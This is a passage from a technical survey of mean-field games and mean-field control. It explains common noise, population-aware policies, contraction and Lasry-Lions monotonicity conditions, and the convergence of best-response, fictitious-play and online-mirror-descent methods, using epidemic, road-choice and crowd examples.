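For 10 states, this is 4.7% with 1,000 agents and 0.47% with 100,000. Each later step multiplies the existing deviation by at most 1 + L_T and adds a new one of this size. For a fixed horizon and Lipschitz rewards, the gap between the N-agent return and the mean-field return therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. If this gap is at most e for every shared policy that depends only on an agent's own state and the time, then the mean-field optimal policy, when used by N agents, has a return within 2e of the best such policy's return.

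The actual error can be much smaller. If all healthy agents in the epidemic go out twice, the infected share at time 1 has variance 0.128/N, and the exact expected cost is 0.9504 − 0.128/N. With 100 agents, the share typically differs from its predicted value by 3.6 percentage points, but the expected cost differs from its predicted value by only 0.0013, because the effects of high and low shares nearly cancel.

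A theorem that Carmona and Laurière take from Motte and Pham covers more general models. For a fixed policy and continuous dynamics, the N-agent distribution converges to the mean-field distribution with probability 1 as N grows. If the costs are also bounded and continuous, the average cost converges too. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It also does not establish how well Q-learning works when the learner sees only N agents, which Carmona and Laurière leave open for the tabular method. For linear dynamics with quadratic costs, they prove that a different algorithm, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly, converges with finite-population data.

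### Shocks that everyone shares

Adding agents does not average out an event that hits all of them at once, such as a storm over a road network or a wave of attacks on every computer. Such common noise keeps μ random even in an infinite population. With ξ for the shock at the current step, the flow equation becomes μ_{h+1} = Φ_h(μ_h, d_h, ξ), and the Bellman equation takes an average over shocks:

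W_h(μ) = max over d of { r̄_h(μ, d) + E W_{h+1}(Φ_h(μ, d, ξ)) }

Because of the shocks, the planner can no longer compute the population distribution's path in advance, so the best rule at each step depends on the current distribution.

Suppose a shared event just before the last decision of the epidemic leaves either 20% or 60% of agents infected, with equal probability. A healthy agent that can observe the share goes out in the first case, where the risk is below the distancing cost of 0.45, and keeps its distance in the second. For an agent that knows only that it is healthy, the milder outcome is twice as likely, since twice as many agents stay healthy in it. It estimates its risk at ⅔ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.33, which is below 0.45, so it goes out in both cases. The informed agent has a lower expected cost of 0.28. This last decision causes no later infections, so the planner and a selfish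 agent would make the same choice, and knowing the distribution is equally useful in control and in a game.

A policy could instead use the history of shocks, from which an agent can work out μ, but with three possible shocks per step there are about 7 × 10^23 histories over 50 steps. Carmona and Laurière prove that, in mean-field control, for any policy that uses the full record of past randomness, there is one that uses only the agent's own state, the current μ and the planner's current random draw and achieves the same value.

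Recent work has extended Q-learning for control to harder forms of common noise. *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field control with common noise, part-I* (2026) develops the theory for shocks that act continuously as Brownian motion, and *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field control with common noise, part-II* (2026) covers learning algorithms for a planner that does not know the model. The probabilities of rare shared shocks are hard to estimate from data, and a wrong estimate can make the computed policy unreliable. *Robust Q-learning for mean-field control under Wasserstein uncertainty in common noise* (2026) therefore allows the probabilities to vary within a set distance of the estimate.

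### Policies that use the distribution

A planner needs to observe the population distribution when the starting distribution is unknown, just as it does under common noise. Suppose the epidemic is equally likely to start with 10% or 20% infected. A planner that can observe the share lets people go out in the first case and tells them to keep their distance in the second. Without this information, the best policy is to send everyone out in both cases, which raises the average cost by 0.0152. The loss is small because the wrong choice at 20% is only slightly worse than the right one. Requiring distance in both cases would raise the average cost by 0.081.

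In games, a policy that is an equilibrium from every starting distribution is called a master policy. The usual equilibrium policy applies to one starting distribution, so agents have to compute a new policy if the population starts from a different one. In *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, Wu, Laurière and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on many starting distributions together, with the time, an agent's state and μ as inputs.

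Their method, online mirror descent, repeatedly evaluates the current policy and adds its Q-function to the sum of all earlier ones. Actions with a higher sum become more likely. Storing and adding up many neural networks would be slow, but the previous policy already contains the information in the old sum. If τ controls how random the policy is, the new policy satisfies

π_new(a | s, μ) ∝ π_old(a | s, μ) × exp( Q(s, μ, a) / τ )

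so one network can learn Q + τ log π_old and replace the whole collection. On seven standard examples, the method converged better than a deep-learning version of fictitious play, which computes best responses to an average of past populations.

To handle common noise, Wu and colleagues give the network the history of shocks as well as μ. Their convergence argument relies on a monotonicity condition, and they focus on models where the population affects rewards but not transitions. The master policy therefore has weaker theoretical support in traffic or epidemics than in crowd motion.

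Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, measure what an agent loses by ignoring the population distribution μ. They compute an approximate equilibrium policy as the expert, then train two imitators on its behaviour, one that observes μ and one that does not. In one environment, people on a beach want to be near a bar but avoid crowds, and lose interest in the bar when more than 10% of them are there. Random events move everyone at certain locations at once.

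The imitator that observed the population distribution μ reproduced the expert's reaction to a crowded bar, while the one that did not observe μ copied only the expert's average action. The imitator that observed μ did better in every setting, across three environments and a range of noise levels. Its advantage in reward was less clear in an environment where people prefer to gather, so ignoring μ does not always reduce reward much.

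Using μ also makes a policy harder to copy safely. Let δ be the largest average difference between the imitator's and the expert's action probabilities at any step, and let r_max be the largest possible reward. Lambrecht and Laurière prove that one imitator in a population of experts earns a return within H² r_max δ of theirs, however strongly the dynamics depend on μ. If the whole population adopts the imitation, however, small errors move μ, and the agents then react to the wrong distribution. The bound on exploitability contains the factor

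(1 + L_T + L_E)^H

where L_E measures how strongly the policy reacts to μ. With L_T = 0.1, a policy with L_E = 0.4 raises the factor over 20 steps from 6.7 to more than 3,000. These are upper bounds, and ignoring μ is no remedy if the equilibrium depends on it. Training the imitator to match the distribution of states and actions that the experts produce, instead of their action probabilities in each state, replaces the exponential factor with one that grows like H².

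## Contractivity: when repeated best responses settle

Because a mean-field equilibrium is a fixed point, a planner cannot find it by maximising the average return as in mean-field control. The oldest method is a loop:

1. Guess a population flow μ.
2. Hold μ fixed and solve the representative agent's decision process backwards, which gives a best response π.
3. Let everyone follow π, and compute the new flow forwards from the starting distribution.
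4. Return to step 2 with the new flow.

If a round ends with the flow it started from, π is an equilibrium. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, each round takes about 12,000 multiplications, far fewer than planning over population distributions requires. However, the flow may never stop changing from one round to the next.

### An equilibrium exists, but the loop can miss it

Guo and Laurière prove that a finite game has at least one equilibrium whenever its rewards and transitions are continuous in the population distribution μ, no matter how strongly the transitions depend on μ.

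The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns maps that assign a set of points to each input. Here the map takes a policy π to the set of all best responses to the flow μ^π. This set is never empty, because every finite decision process has an optimal policy. It is also convex, because an agent that randomises between two optimal actions does as well as with either one. By continuity, if a sequence of policies converges, and a best response to each of them converges too, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the policies. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set of best responses, which makes it an equilibrium.

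The theorem gives no way to find that policy, and the loop can fail to settle even in a trivial game. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) gives an example in which all agents start in the centre, move left or right, and then receive a penalty equal to the share of agents on their own side. In equilibrium, half go each way. If the first guess puts 51% on the left, the best response is to go right. Once everyone does so, the best response is to go left, and the population alternates forever.

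### Three conditions called contractive

To rule out such cycles, many papers assume that the game is "contractive", but they use the word for different conditions.

**Contraction of the loop map.** Let Γ be the map from one flow to the next in the loop above, and let d be the largest total variation distance between two flows at any step. Γ is a contraction if, for some λ < 1 and every pair of flows,

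d(Γ(μ), Γ(μ')) ≤ λ · d(μ, μ')

Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one equilibrium flow μ*, and the loop converges to it from any starting guess. After k rounds,

d(μ^(k), μ*) ≤ λ^k · d(μ^(0), μ*)

With λ = 0.5, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after seven rounds. The theorem also provides a stopping rule, because the remaining error is at most λ/(1 − λ) times the last change in the flow.

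**Contraction of the population update under a fixed policy.** This property concerns whether one step of the flow equation brings two different populations closer together when the policy is held fixed. It depends on the agents' transition dynamics, not their rewards, and it affects how much data a learner needs.

Some papers assume that the Lipschitz constants L_T and L_r are small and use this, usually with further assumptions, to show that the loop map is a contraction.

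Neither of the last two conditions is enough to make the loop converge. In the left-right game, a fixed policy sends the same share of agents left whatever happened in the previous round, so any two populations become identical after one update, and L_T is also zero. Making L_r small does not help, because all agents still choose the emptier side even if the penalty is a million times smaller.

The loop can also converge when the population update is not a contraction. In the two-decision epidemic, if all healthy agents go out, an infected share of i becomes 2i − i², so a small gap between two populations with few infections nearly doubles. But going out at time 0 is the best response to every flow, so the loop reaches the equilibrium by its second round.

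Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mean-Field Games*, keep these effects apart in their condition for a unique equilibrium,

d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1

where d₁ bounds how fast the best response changes with the flow, d₂ bounds how fast the flow changes with the policy, and d₃ is the factor for the population update under a fixed policy. Their transitions may depend on the joint distribution of states and actions. The third term appears because each round of their loop updates the previous population instead of recomputing the flow from the start.

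Cui and Koeppl recompute the whole flow, so their condition is a product of two constants, c₁c₂ < 1. The feedback from population-dependent transitions is then part of c₂, the constant for the map from policies to flows. If two policies differ by at most δ in every state, the distance between their populations grows by a factor of at most 1 + L_T per step, plus a new difference of δ. After n steps, this gives

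c₂ ≤ ( (1 + L_T)^n − 1 ) / L_T

or simply n when L_T = 0. Over 20 steps, the bound is 20 for L_T = 0, about 57 for L_T = 0.1 and about 6,650 for L_T = 0.5. To guarantee contraction from this bound when L_T = 0.5, the best response would have to change less than 1/6,650 as fast as the flow.

### Why a greedy response jumps

A greedy best response puts all probability on the action with the highest value, or splits it equally among tied actions. Cui and Koeppl prove that, under this rule, the loop map of a finite game is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous.

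A finite game has finitely many greedy policies, so the loop can produce only finitely many flows. The input, however, can vary continuously between any two flows, so the output must jump somewhere unless it is the same for every input. A contraction cannot jump, so the greedy loop is a contraction only if every flow leads to the same next flow, as in games where one action is always best.

The best-response loop can converge even without contraction. With finitely many policies and a fixed rule for ties, it must eventually return to a policy it has already produced and then repeat the same sequence. It therefore ends either at an equilibrium or in a cycle, and it must cycle if no greedy policy is an equilibrium.

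### Smoothing the response

The usual remedy is the softmax, or Boltzmann, policy, which gives better actions more probability without excluding the others:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with the flow held fixed. When the temperature τ is high, the agent chooses almost uniformly, and when it is low, the agent is almost greedy. A small change in Q now changes the policy only slightly, in proportion to 1/τ.

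The two roads from the discussion of potential games show what this gains and costs. Let p be the share of drivers on road A. The rewards are the travel times with a minus sign, and adding half an hour to both leaves every choice unchanged and gives payoffs of

road A: 0.5 − p

road B: −(1 − p)

Road A is better by 1.5 − 2p, so the equilibrium is p = 0.75. The greedy loop never reaches it. If p is below 0.75, everyone takes A, which makes B better, so everyone switches to B and the cycle repeats.

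With softmax, the next share on road A is

B(p) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(1.5 − 2p)/τ ) )

The slope of B lies between −1/(2τ) and 0, so the loop is a contraction whenever τ is above 0.5. At τ = 1, the error at least halves every round. If nobody starts on road A, the share on that road is 0.818, 0.466, 0.638, 0.556 and 0.596 over the next five rounds, and it settles near 0.583.

This is well short of 0.75. Road A then takes 35 minutes and road B takes 55, but 42% of drivers choose B because the policy randomises. A driver who always took A would save an average of 0.14 hours, or about 8 minutes. This saving is the exploitability of the smoothed solution, and more rounds cannot reduce it.

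A lower temperature reduces the bias but makes the response steeper. At τ = 0.25, the fixed point is near 0.665 and the exploitability falls to 0.057, or 3.4 minutes. The slope there is about −1.8, so a small error changes sign and grows by 80% each round. The loop eventually alternates between 12.5% and 99.3% of drivers on road A. Without damping, the loop stops converging once τ falls below about 0.47, where the exploitability is still 0.09.

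### Damping

Damping means moving only part of the way to the new flow. With an update rate α between 0 and 1, the next share is

(1 − α)p + αB(p)

The damped update has the same fixed points as B, so damping adds no bias, but its slope is 1 − α + αB'(p). At τ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, this slope lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the loop is a contraction again. From p = 0, the shares are 0.499, 0.690, 0.654, 0.669 and 0.663, which approach the fixed point that the undamped loop could not reach.

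For this model, Guo and Laurière's analysis guarantees contraction for α ≤ 1 if

α < 2 / ( 1 + 1/(2τ) )

The table shows how lower temperatures require smaller steps.

| Temperature τ | Share on road A at the fixed point | Exploitability (hours) | Loop without damping | Update rates that guarantee contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.140 | Settles | Any up to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.665 | 0.057 | Alternates between 0.125 and 0.993 | Below 0.67 |
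| 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.003 | Alternates between 0 and 1 | Below 0.039 |

Damping thus allows a temperature low enough to make the bias negligible, but convergence slows. With the best constant update rate, the number of rounds guaranteed to reduce an error to 1% rises from 7 at τ = 0.25 to about 118 at τ = 0.01.

Guo and Laurière also give a condition for games with many states and steps. Let Φ be the single-valued map from a flow to the next flow, and let G(ν) = ν − Φ(ν) be the amount by which a flow fails to reproduce itself. Suppose that for some m > 0 and M, and every pair of flows,

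⟨G(ν) − G(ν'), ν − ν'⟩ ≥ m ‖ν − ν'‖²

‖G(ν) − G(ν')‖ ≤ M ‖ν − ν'‖

The damped loop is then a contraction whenever α ≤ 1 and α < 2m/M². The first inequality means that a step against G tends to bring two flows together, and the second limits how far the step can overshoot. On the two roads at τ = 0.25, m is 1 and M is 3, so the condition guarantees contraction for α up to 0.22. The exact limit is 0.67, so the condition is stricter than necessary here.

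The first inequality fails when agents prefer company. Suppose people choose between two meeting places, and the reward is the share of people at the same place. At τ = 0.25, an even split is a fixed point with slope +2. The damped slope is 1 + α, which exceeds 1 for every positive α. Damping doesn't help because it only prevents overshooting, and here the error grows without changing sign. If 51% of people start at one place, the loop moves towards a population with about 98% at that place.

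That outcome is close to a true equilibrium. The same game has another equilibrium with everyone at the other place. The starting guess determines which of the two the loop approaches. The loop cannot be a contraction in such a game, because a contraction has only one fixed point. Cui and Koeppl make the same point with a herd that can gather at any of several hunting grounds.

In fictitious play, the update rate shrinks as 1/k, where k is the round number. Its convergence proofs, like those for online mirror descent, mostly rely on monotonicity rather than contraction.

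### From two roads to larger games

Cui and Koeppl prove that a high enough temperature makes the softmax loop a contraction in any finite-horizon game with finitely many states and actions and Lipschitz rewards and transitions, even if the transitions depend on μ. They also prove that the smoothed equilibria become arbitrarily good approximate equilibria as the temperature falls to zero. But no theorem guarantees that a single temperature gives both convergence and a small error.

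If the policy is uniform in the high-temperature limit, their sufficient condition is

τ > ½ |A| (|A| − 1) K_Q K_Ψ

where |A| is the number of actions, K_Q bounds how fast action values change with the flow, and K_Ψ bounds how fast the flow changes with the policy. K_Ψ is the constant c₂ from above, so strong population-dependent dynamics can push the guaranteed temperature very high. The loop may converge at lower temperatures. In the left-right game, the formula requires τ > 1, but the loop already converged at 0.7. Smoothing also causes no bias in that game, because the equilibrium is itself uniform.

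The proofs cover two ways to smooth the best response. One applies the softmax to ordinary action values, as on the two roads. The other, entropy regularization, rewards randomising by adding a bonus equal to τ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. The best response is again a softmax, but its action values include future bonuses. The two methods coincide when the agent makes only one decision.

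In an epidemic game with 50 steps, the greedy loop did not converge. The softmax loop at τ = 0.07 produced plausible behavior. Agents kept their distance while infections were high, became indifferent as infections fell, and stopped taking precautions near the end, when an infection could no longer harm them much.

With a uniform prior, the best exploitability in this game was about 0.281. Cui and Koeppl reduced it to about 0.068 by changing the policy towards which the softmax pulls. In place of the uniform policy, they used a prior q,

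π(a | s) ∝ q(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

and repeatedly replaced q with the latest result. A high temperature then keeps the agent close to a policy that is already good, instead of making it act at random.

Smoothing with the uniform prior failed in a taxi game too large for exact calculation, where the program estimated action values with a neural network. Most states in this game require one specific action, and the uniform policy has an exploitability of about 35. The loop kept oscillating at temperatures low enough for good behaviour. Updating the prior might have helped, but testing this required too much computation.

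### When the learner must estimate the response

Greedy responses magnify small errors in the action values. If two actions both have a value of 1, the greedy rule chooses each with probability one half, but if an estimate lowers one value to 0.999, the rule never chooses that action. Q-learning never returns exact values, and *A General Framework for Learning Mean-Field Games* (2020) identifies this magnification as the reason that simply putting Q-learning inside the loop is unstable.

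Guo and colleagues' algorithm, GMF-Q, changes this naive version in two ways. In each round, it holds the population distribution fixed, runs Q-learning for a set number of updates, and forms a softmax policy from the estimated values. A simulator then returns the next population distribution, which the algorithm rounds to the nearest point on a finite grid. The simulator must accept any population distribution, which is a strong assumption.

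The rounding is there because softmax is close to the greedy policy only when the best action is clearly better than the next one. Over a continuum of distributions, the gap between the two actions' values can be arbitrarily small, but on a finite grid it has a positive minimum. For a tolerance of ε, the theorem sets the temperature to this minimum gap divided by log(1/ε). With a gap of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the temperature is about 0.02.

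The convergence theorem covers few finite games. It assumes d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1 for the unsmoothed best response, so that response must change gradually with the population. With finitely many actions and ties split equally, the best response takes only finitely many values, and by the argument above it can change gradually only if it is constant. The evidence for the algorithm therefore comes mainly from its experiment.

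In that experiment, advertisers bid repeatedly for space on web pages. The winner pays the second-highest bid, and an advertiser that wins with too small a budget pays a penalty. The state is the advertiser's remaining budget and the action is its bid, each with ten possible values. Other advertisers' bids affect the chance of winning and the price, so the rewards and transitions depend on the population, and the learner knows neither in advance.

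GMF-Q converged after about 10 rounds, with 2,000 Q-learning updates in each and a temperature of 0.25. The naive version still fluctuated with 10,000 updates per round. With 10,000 updates, GMF-Q's action values were within 10% of those from a version that had access to the model. This comparison measures only the learning error, because both of these versions use softmax and share its bias.

A test with 20 advertisers does include the bias, because it measures how much an advertiser could gain by deviating, as a fraction of the best value it could obtain. This gain averaged 0.065 for GMF-Q, 0.101 for a method in which each agent responds to the others' average action, and 0.220 for agents that learned while ignoring one another. GMF-Q's error fell as the number of advertisers grew, while the other two methods' errors rose.

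### Wider conditions in 2026

Recent work keeps the smoothing but looks for weaker conditions under which the loop converges. The four papers below all allow transitions to depend on μ, within limits.

Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms …*, study games with a discount factor γ in which errors at different steps can receive different weights. For a single population, let e_t be the distance between two input flows at step t. After one round, the distance at step t + 1 is at most

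(K̄ + b) e_t + b ( γ e_{t+1} + γ² e_{t+2} + … )

K̄ is the factor for the population update under a fixed policy. The constant b measures the additional change caused by agents adjusting their policies, and stronger regularization reduces b. Later steps appear because agents look ahead.

If the allowed error at step t is proportional to r^t, each round multiplies the weighted error by at most

V(r) = (K̄ + b)/r + bγ/(1 − γr)

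The loop converges for every horizon if V(r) < 1 for some suitable r below 1/γ. Setting r = 1 makes the weights equal and gives the stricter condition for stationary equilibria, V(1) < 1. For example, with γ = 0.9, K̄ = 0.55 and b = 0.05, V(1) is 1.05, so the stationary condition fails. The finite-horizon loop still converges because V(0.86) is about 0.90.

The limits are still tight. A single constant K bounds how much transition probabilities change with the population, the agent's state and its action, and K̄ is at least 1.5K. The values in the example are possible with K = 0.2, so under the same action, the next-state distributions from any two states are at most 0.1 apart in total variation. The regularization must also be more than four times the largest cost difference between two states. In crowd motion on a large grid, agents on distant squares cannot reach the same square in one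 step, so K is at least 2 and the condition fails unless γ is below one third.

Weights also help in continuous time, where the condition for contraction usually becomes stricter as the horizon grows. In *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games*, Yan, Aydın and Başar (2026) multiply errors at time t by e^(−ηt). A large enough η offsets the growth of population errors over time, but it gives more relative weight to early errors, which depend on the whole future because agents look ahead. The discount rate must be high enough to offset this effect. The resulting condition is the same for every horizon, including an infinite one. Transition rates may depend on μ if they are Lipschitz. Discounting changes the game, but the paper also bounds the distance between the discounted and undiscounted equilibria.

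A long-run average reward has no discount factor, so *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) relies on randomness in the transitions instead. It assumes that the next-state probabilities from every state, under every action and population, share a common part whose total mass is at least some fixed amount. If this mass is 0.2, then with probability 0.2 an agent's next state is drawn from one distribution that does not depend on its current state or action.

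The loop map is a contraction if the Lipschitz constant of the transitions is below this common mass and the temperature is above an explicit threshold, even when rewards and transitions both depend on μ. The equilibrium population is then unique, and the loop converges to it geometrically. The assumption fails in the same grid example because agents on distant squares have no possible next state in common.

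Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Infinite Horizon Mean-Field Terminal Value Problem*, approximate a stationary equilibrium without requiring the stationary loop to be a contraction. They solve a long finite-horizon game and adjust the action values at the final step until one more backward step leaves them unchanged. The method instead requires the finite-horizon loop to be a contraction for every starting distribution, which is a weaker condition. It also requires a small enough discount factor and a unique solution for each choice of final values.

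Under these assumptions, the method works even in games with several stationary equilibria, where the stationary loop cannot be a contraction. Aydın and colleagues give an example in which the method finds a stationary equilibrium but earlier algorithms do not. Transitions may depend on μ, but the planner must know or estimate them first.

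## Monotonicity: when crowding guarantees one equilibrium

The two-road game has exactly one equilibrium, with 75% of drivers on road A, because each road gets slower as it fills. The greedy best-response loop still never settles. Lasry and Lions generalized this aversion to crowds into a condition called monotonicity. A monotone game has only one equilibrium flow, and algorithms that average over many rounds can find it even when the greedy loop cycles. Most of these results assume that the population affects rewards but not transitions.

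### The Lasry-Lions condition

For two state-action distributions ν and ν', let

⟨r_h(ν), ν'⟩ = Σ_{s,a} r_h(s, a, ν) ν'(s, a)

This is the average reward at step h of a small group of agents distributed as ν' inside a population distributed as ν. Guo and Laurière call a game Lasry-Lions monotone if its transitions do not depend on the population and, for every step and every two distinct distributions,

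⟨r_h(ν) − r_h(ν'), ν − ν'⟩ < 0

The difference ν − ν' is positive at state-action pairs where ν has more agents and negative where it has fewer. The inequality therefore means that, in a weighted sum, rewards are lower where there are more agents. A few rewards may rise with crowding if others fall enough.

The standard example is a congestion penalty, r_h(s, a, ν) = r_h⁰(s, a) − λν(s, a) with λ > 0. The fixed part cancels, which leaves

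⟨r_h(ν) − r_h(ν'), ν − ν'⟩ = −λ Σ_{s,a} (ν(s, a) − ν'(s, a))²

This is negative whenever ν and ν' differ. In the two-road example, λ is 1, so comparing a 75% share on road A with a 50% share gives −2 × 0.25² = −0.125. The sign is the same for any positive λ, whereas a contraction proof works only if agents respond weakly to the population.

Many papers use a version of the condition for rewards that split into two parts, one that depends on state and action and another, g(s, μ). The inequality then applies only to g, and its weak form allows equality. A penalty of log μ(s), common in crowd models, satisfies the inequality because the logarithm increases with density.

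Monotonicity and having a potential are separate properties. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rock-paper-scissors game as a test, in which an agent's reward is the share of agents it beats minus the share that beat it. The sum above is then exactly zero, so the weak condition holds, but the game has no potential. A game can also have a potential without being monotone, as when agents prefer to be where others are.

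### Herding and several equilibria

The condition fails in the game with two meeting places, where the reward is the share of people at the same place. If p and p' are two possible shares at the first place, the sum is 2(p − p')², which is positive whenever the shares differ. The game has two equilibria with everyone at one place and a third with an even split, where both places give the same reward.

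The same game can have better and worse equilibria. Guo and Laurière describe animals that gather for protection from predators. In the one-move version, suppose one refuge is worth 1 and another is worth 3 when the whole group is there. An animal that goes alone to the better refuge gets nothing, so it is also an equilibrium for the whole group to be at the worse one.

*Bench-MFG* includes a beach with two bars, where people like crowds. If they like crowds much more than they like being near a bar, and moving carries little penalty, the game has exactly two stationary equilibria, each with everyone at one bar. Two of the tested algorithms reached different equilibria. Low exploitability therefore does not show which equilibrium an algorithm has found, and listing them all requires other tools, such as the optimisation formulation MF-OMO.

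A game that violates monotonicity can still have a single equilibrium. If the first meeting place offers an extra reward of 2, it is always the better choice, so everyone goes there.

### Why two equilibrium flows cannot coexist

To prove uniqueness, suppose that π and π' are equilibrium policies with different state-action flows, ν and ν'. Because the transitions are fixed, an agent that follows π' has the flow ν' whatever the others do. Its return in population ν is therefore the sum over steps h of ⟨r_h(ν_h), ν'_h⟩.

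No agent in population ν gains by switching from π to π':

0 ≤ Σ_h ⟨r_h(ν_h), ν_h − ν'_h⟩

Likewise, no agent in population ν' gains by switching from π' to π:

0 ≤ Σ_h ⟨r_h(ν'_h), ν'_h − ν_h⟩

Adding the two inequalities gives

0 ≤ Σ_h ⟨r_h(ν_h) − r_h(ν'_h), ν_h − ν'_h⟩

But monotonicity makes the right-hand side negative, a contradiction. Since continuity already guarantees that some equilibrium exists, there is exactly one equilibrium flow.

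The flow also determines the policy in every state that agents reach, even when the best response is not unique. At the two-road equilibrium, both roads take 45 minutes, so a single driver can choose either, but only a policy that chooses road A with probability 0.75 reproduces the flow.

### Where the proof fails

If transitions depend on the population, an agent that follows π' in population ν no longer has the flow ν'. In the two-decision epidemic, if everyone keeps distance at time 0 and goes out at time 1, 36% of agents are infected at time 2. If only one agent does this while the others go out twice, it faces a higher risk at time 1, and its probability of being infected at time 2 is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.36 = 48.8%.

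So ν' satisfies the flow equation with the transition probabilities of its own population, but not with those of ν. There may be no policy that produces ν' in the decision process that ν defines. The equilibrium inequality for ν then does not apply to ν', and adding the two inequalities no longer gives the monotonicity sum.

A game with monotone rewards can have several equilibria, so this is more than a gap in the proof. Suppose all agents start in a room with two heavy doors. They each choose a door at step 1 and push it at step 2, getting through with probability equal to the share of agents at that door. At step 3, each agent outside receives 1. At every step, each agent also loses 0.1 times the share of agents in its own state, so the rewards satisfy the Lasry-Lions inequality for state distributions.

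If everyone chooses the left door, they all get through and receive 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. An agent that goes to the right door alone stays inside and ends with −0.1. Everyone choosing the left door is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing the right. Crowding lowers the rewards slightly, but agents gain much more from its effect on the transitions.

The equilibrium can still be unique when the population has a weaker effect on transitions. If the probability of getting through a door rises only from 50% to 55% as the share of agents there goes from 0 to 1, the crowding penalty outweighs the benefit of having others at the same door, so an even split is the only equilibrium. A useful uniqueness condition for such games must account for both effects.

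The inequality that Guo and Laurière use for the damped loop does this. It is a monotonicity condition on the whole map from one flow to the next, so transitions may depend on the population. However, verifying it requires checking the combined effect of the agents' response and the dynamics, which is harder than inspecting a reward formula.

### Displacement monotonicity

Displacement monotonicity is a separate condition for agents with positions in continuous space. Let F(x, μ) be an agent's cost at position x, and let X and Y be random positions with distributions μ and μ'. The condition requires, for every way of pairing X with Y,

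E{ (∇F(X, μ) − ∇F(Y, μ')) · (X − Y) } ≥ 0

where ∇F is the gradient with respect to position. Suppose that each agent's cost is half its squared distance from the population's mean position. This rewards herding and violates the Lasry-Lions condition whenever the two means differ. Yet the expression above equals the variance of X − Y, or its total over the coordinates, which is never negative.

Guo and Laurière cite Mészáros and Mou (2024), who show that displacement monotonicity ensures that the equilibrium is unique over any time horizon in games without individual noise, including crowd models in which the cost of moving depends on the crowd. The condition has no direct counterpart when states are only labels, because it requires a gradient and a difference between positions.

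### Fictitious play: averaging the populations

Fictitious play is the damped loop with an update rate that shrinks over time. Each round j has four steps:

1. Compute a best response π^j to the current average flow.
2. Compute the flow that results if everyone follows π^j.
3. Add this flow to the average with weight 1/j, so that all rounds count equally.
4. Average the policies, weighting each one in every state by the share of agents it brings there.

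In symbols, the average policy is

π̄_h(a | s) = Σ_i μ_h^{π^i}(s) π_h^i(a | s) / Σ_i μ_h^{π^i}(s)

This policy produces exactly the average flow when transitions are fixed, but Guo and Laurière note that it generally does not when transitions depend on the population. The algorithm's two outputs may therefore disagree until the algorithm is close to an equilibrium.

In the two-road example, if the first guess puts 20% of drivers on road A and counts as one round in the average, the average share on road A is 60%, 73%, 80%, 64%, 70% and 74% over the next six rounds. Each best response still sends everyone to one road, but its effect on the average shrinks. After 100 rounds, the average is within one percentage point of 75%.

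Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, proved a convergence rate for a continuous version, where a learning time t replaces the round number. Let ν̄ be the average flow, ν^BR the flow of an agent playing the best response to it, and φ the exploitability of the average policy. With inner products now summed over all steps of the game,

φ = ⟨r(ν̄), ν^BR − ν̄⟩ and dν̄/dt = (ν^BR − ν̄)/t

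For smooth rewards, the main argument is a short calculation. Since ν^BR is already optimal, small changes in it do not affect φ to first order. Differentiating the rest gives

dφ/dt = t ⟨dr(ν̄)/dt, dν̄/dt⟩ − φ/t

Monotonicity makes the first term zero or negative, so φ falls at least as fast as 1/t. This argument also needs fixed transitions, because ν^BR and ν̄ must be possible flows in the same decision process.

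Perrin and colleagues only conjectured a slower rate, 1/√t, for the discrete algorithm. At that rate, cutting exploitability tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds. *Finite mean field games* (2018) had already proved that discrete fictitious play converges in finite monotone games, but did not give a rate.

Perrin and colleagues used the discrete algorithm in their experiments. In one, a version of the beach game with 100 locations, the bar could close halfway through. The learned population moved away from the bar before the possible closing time and returned if it stayed open. Exploitability fell roughly as 1/t when the program computed best responses exactly, and more slowly when it estimated them by Q-learning. The largest test was a maze on a 100 × 100 grid.

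In another test, agents on a line of 100 states are drawn towards the population's mean position, which appears in both the rewards and the transitions. The theorem does not cover this game, because the rewards violate the Lasry-Lions inequality and the dynamics depend on μ, yet exploitability again fell at a rate close to 1/t. Fictitious play can evidently work outside the monotone class, but one game is little basis for a general rule.

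### Online mirror descent: adding up action values

In a large game, computing a best response every round is expensive. Online mirror descent, the method behind the master policies described earlier, only evaluates the current policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the flow that results if everyone follows the current policy.
2. Holding that flow fixed, compute the policy's action values Q by working backwards. Future actions follow the policy itself, so there is no maximisation.
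3. Add α times Q to a running total y, where α is the step size.
4. Choose the next policy by softmax: π(a | s) ∝ exp( y(s, a) ).

Unlike the softmax loop with a fixed temperature, the method has no built-in bias. The totals for two actions keep moving apart as long as one action is better, so the policy can settle only where all the actions it uses are equally good. On the two roads with α = 1, starting from an even split, the share on road A goes through 0.622, 0.680, 0.710, 0.726 and 0.735 as it approaches 0.75, whereas the softmax loop at temperature 1 stopped at 0.583. Near the equilibrium, however, any step size α above about 5.3 makes the share overshoot by more each round.

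Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, proved convergence in continuous learning time. They measured the distance from an equilibrium policy π* by

D(π) = Σ_h Σ_s μ_h^{π*}(s) KL( π*_h(· | s), π_h(· | s) )

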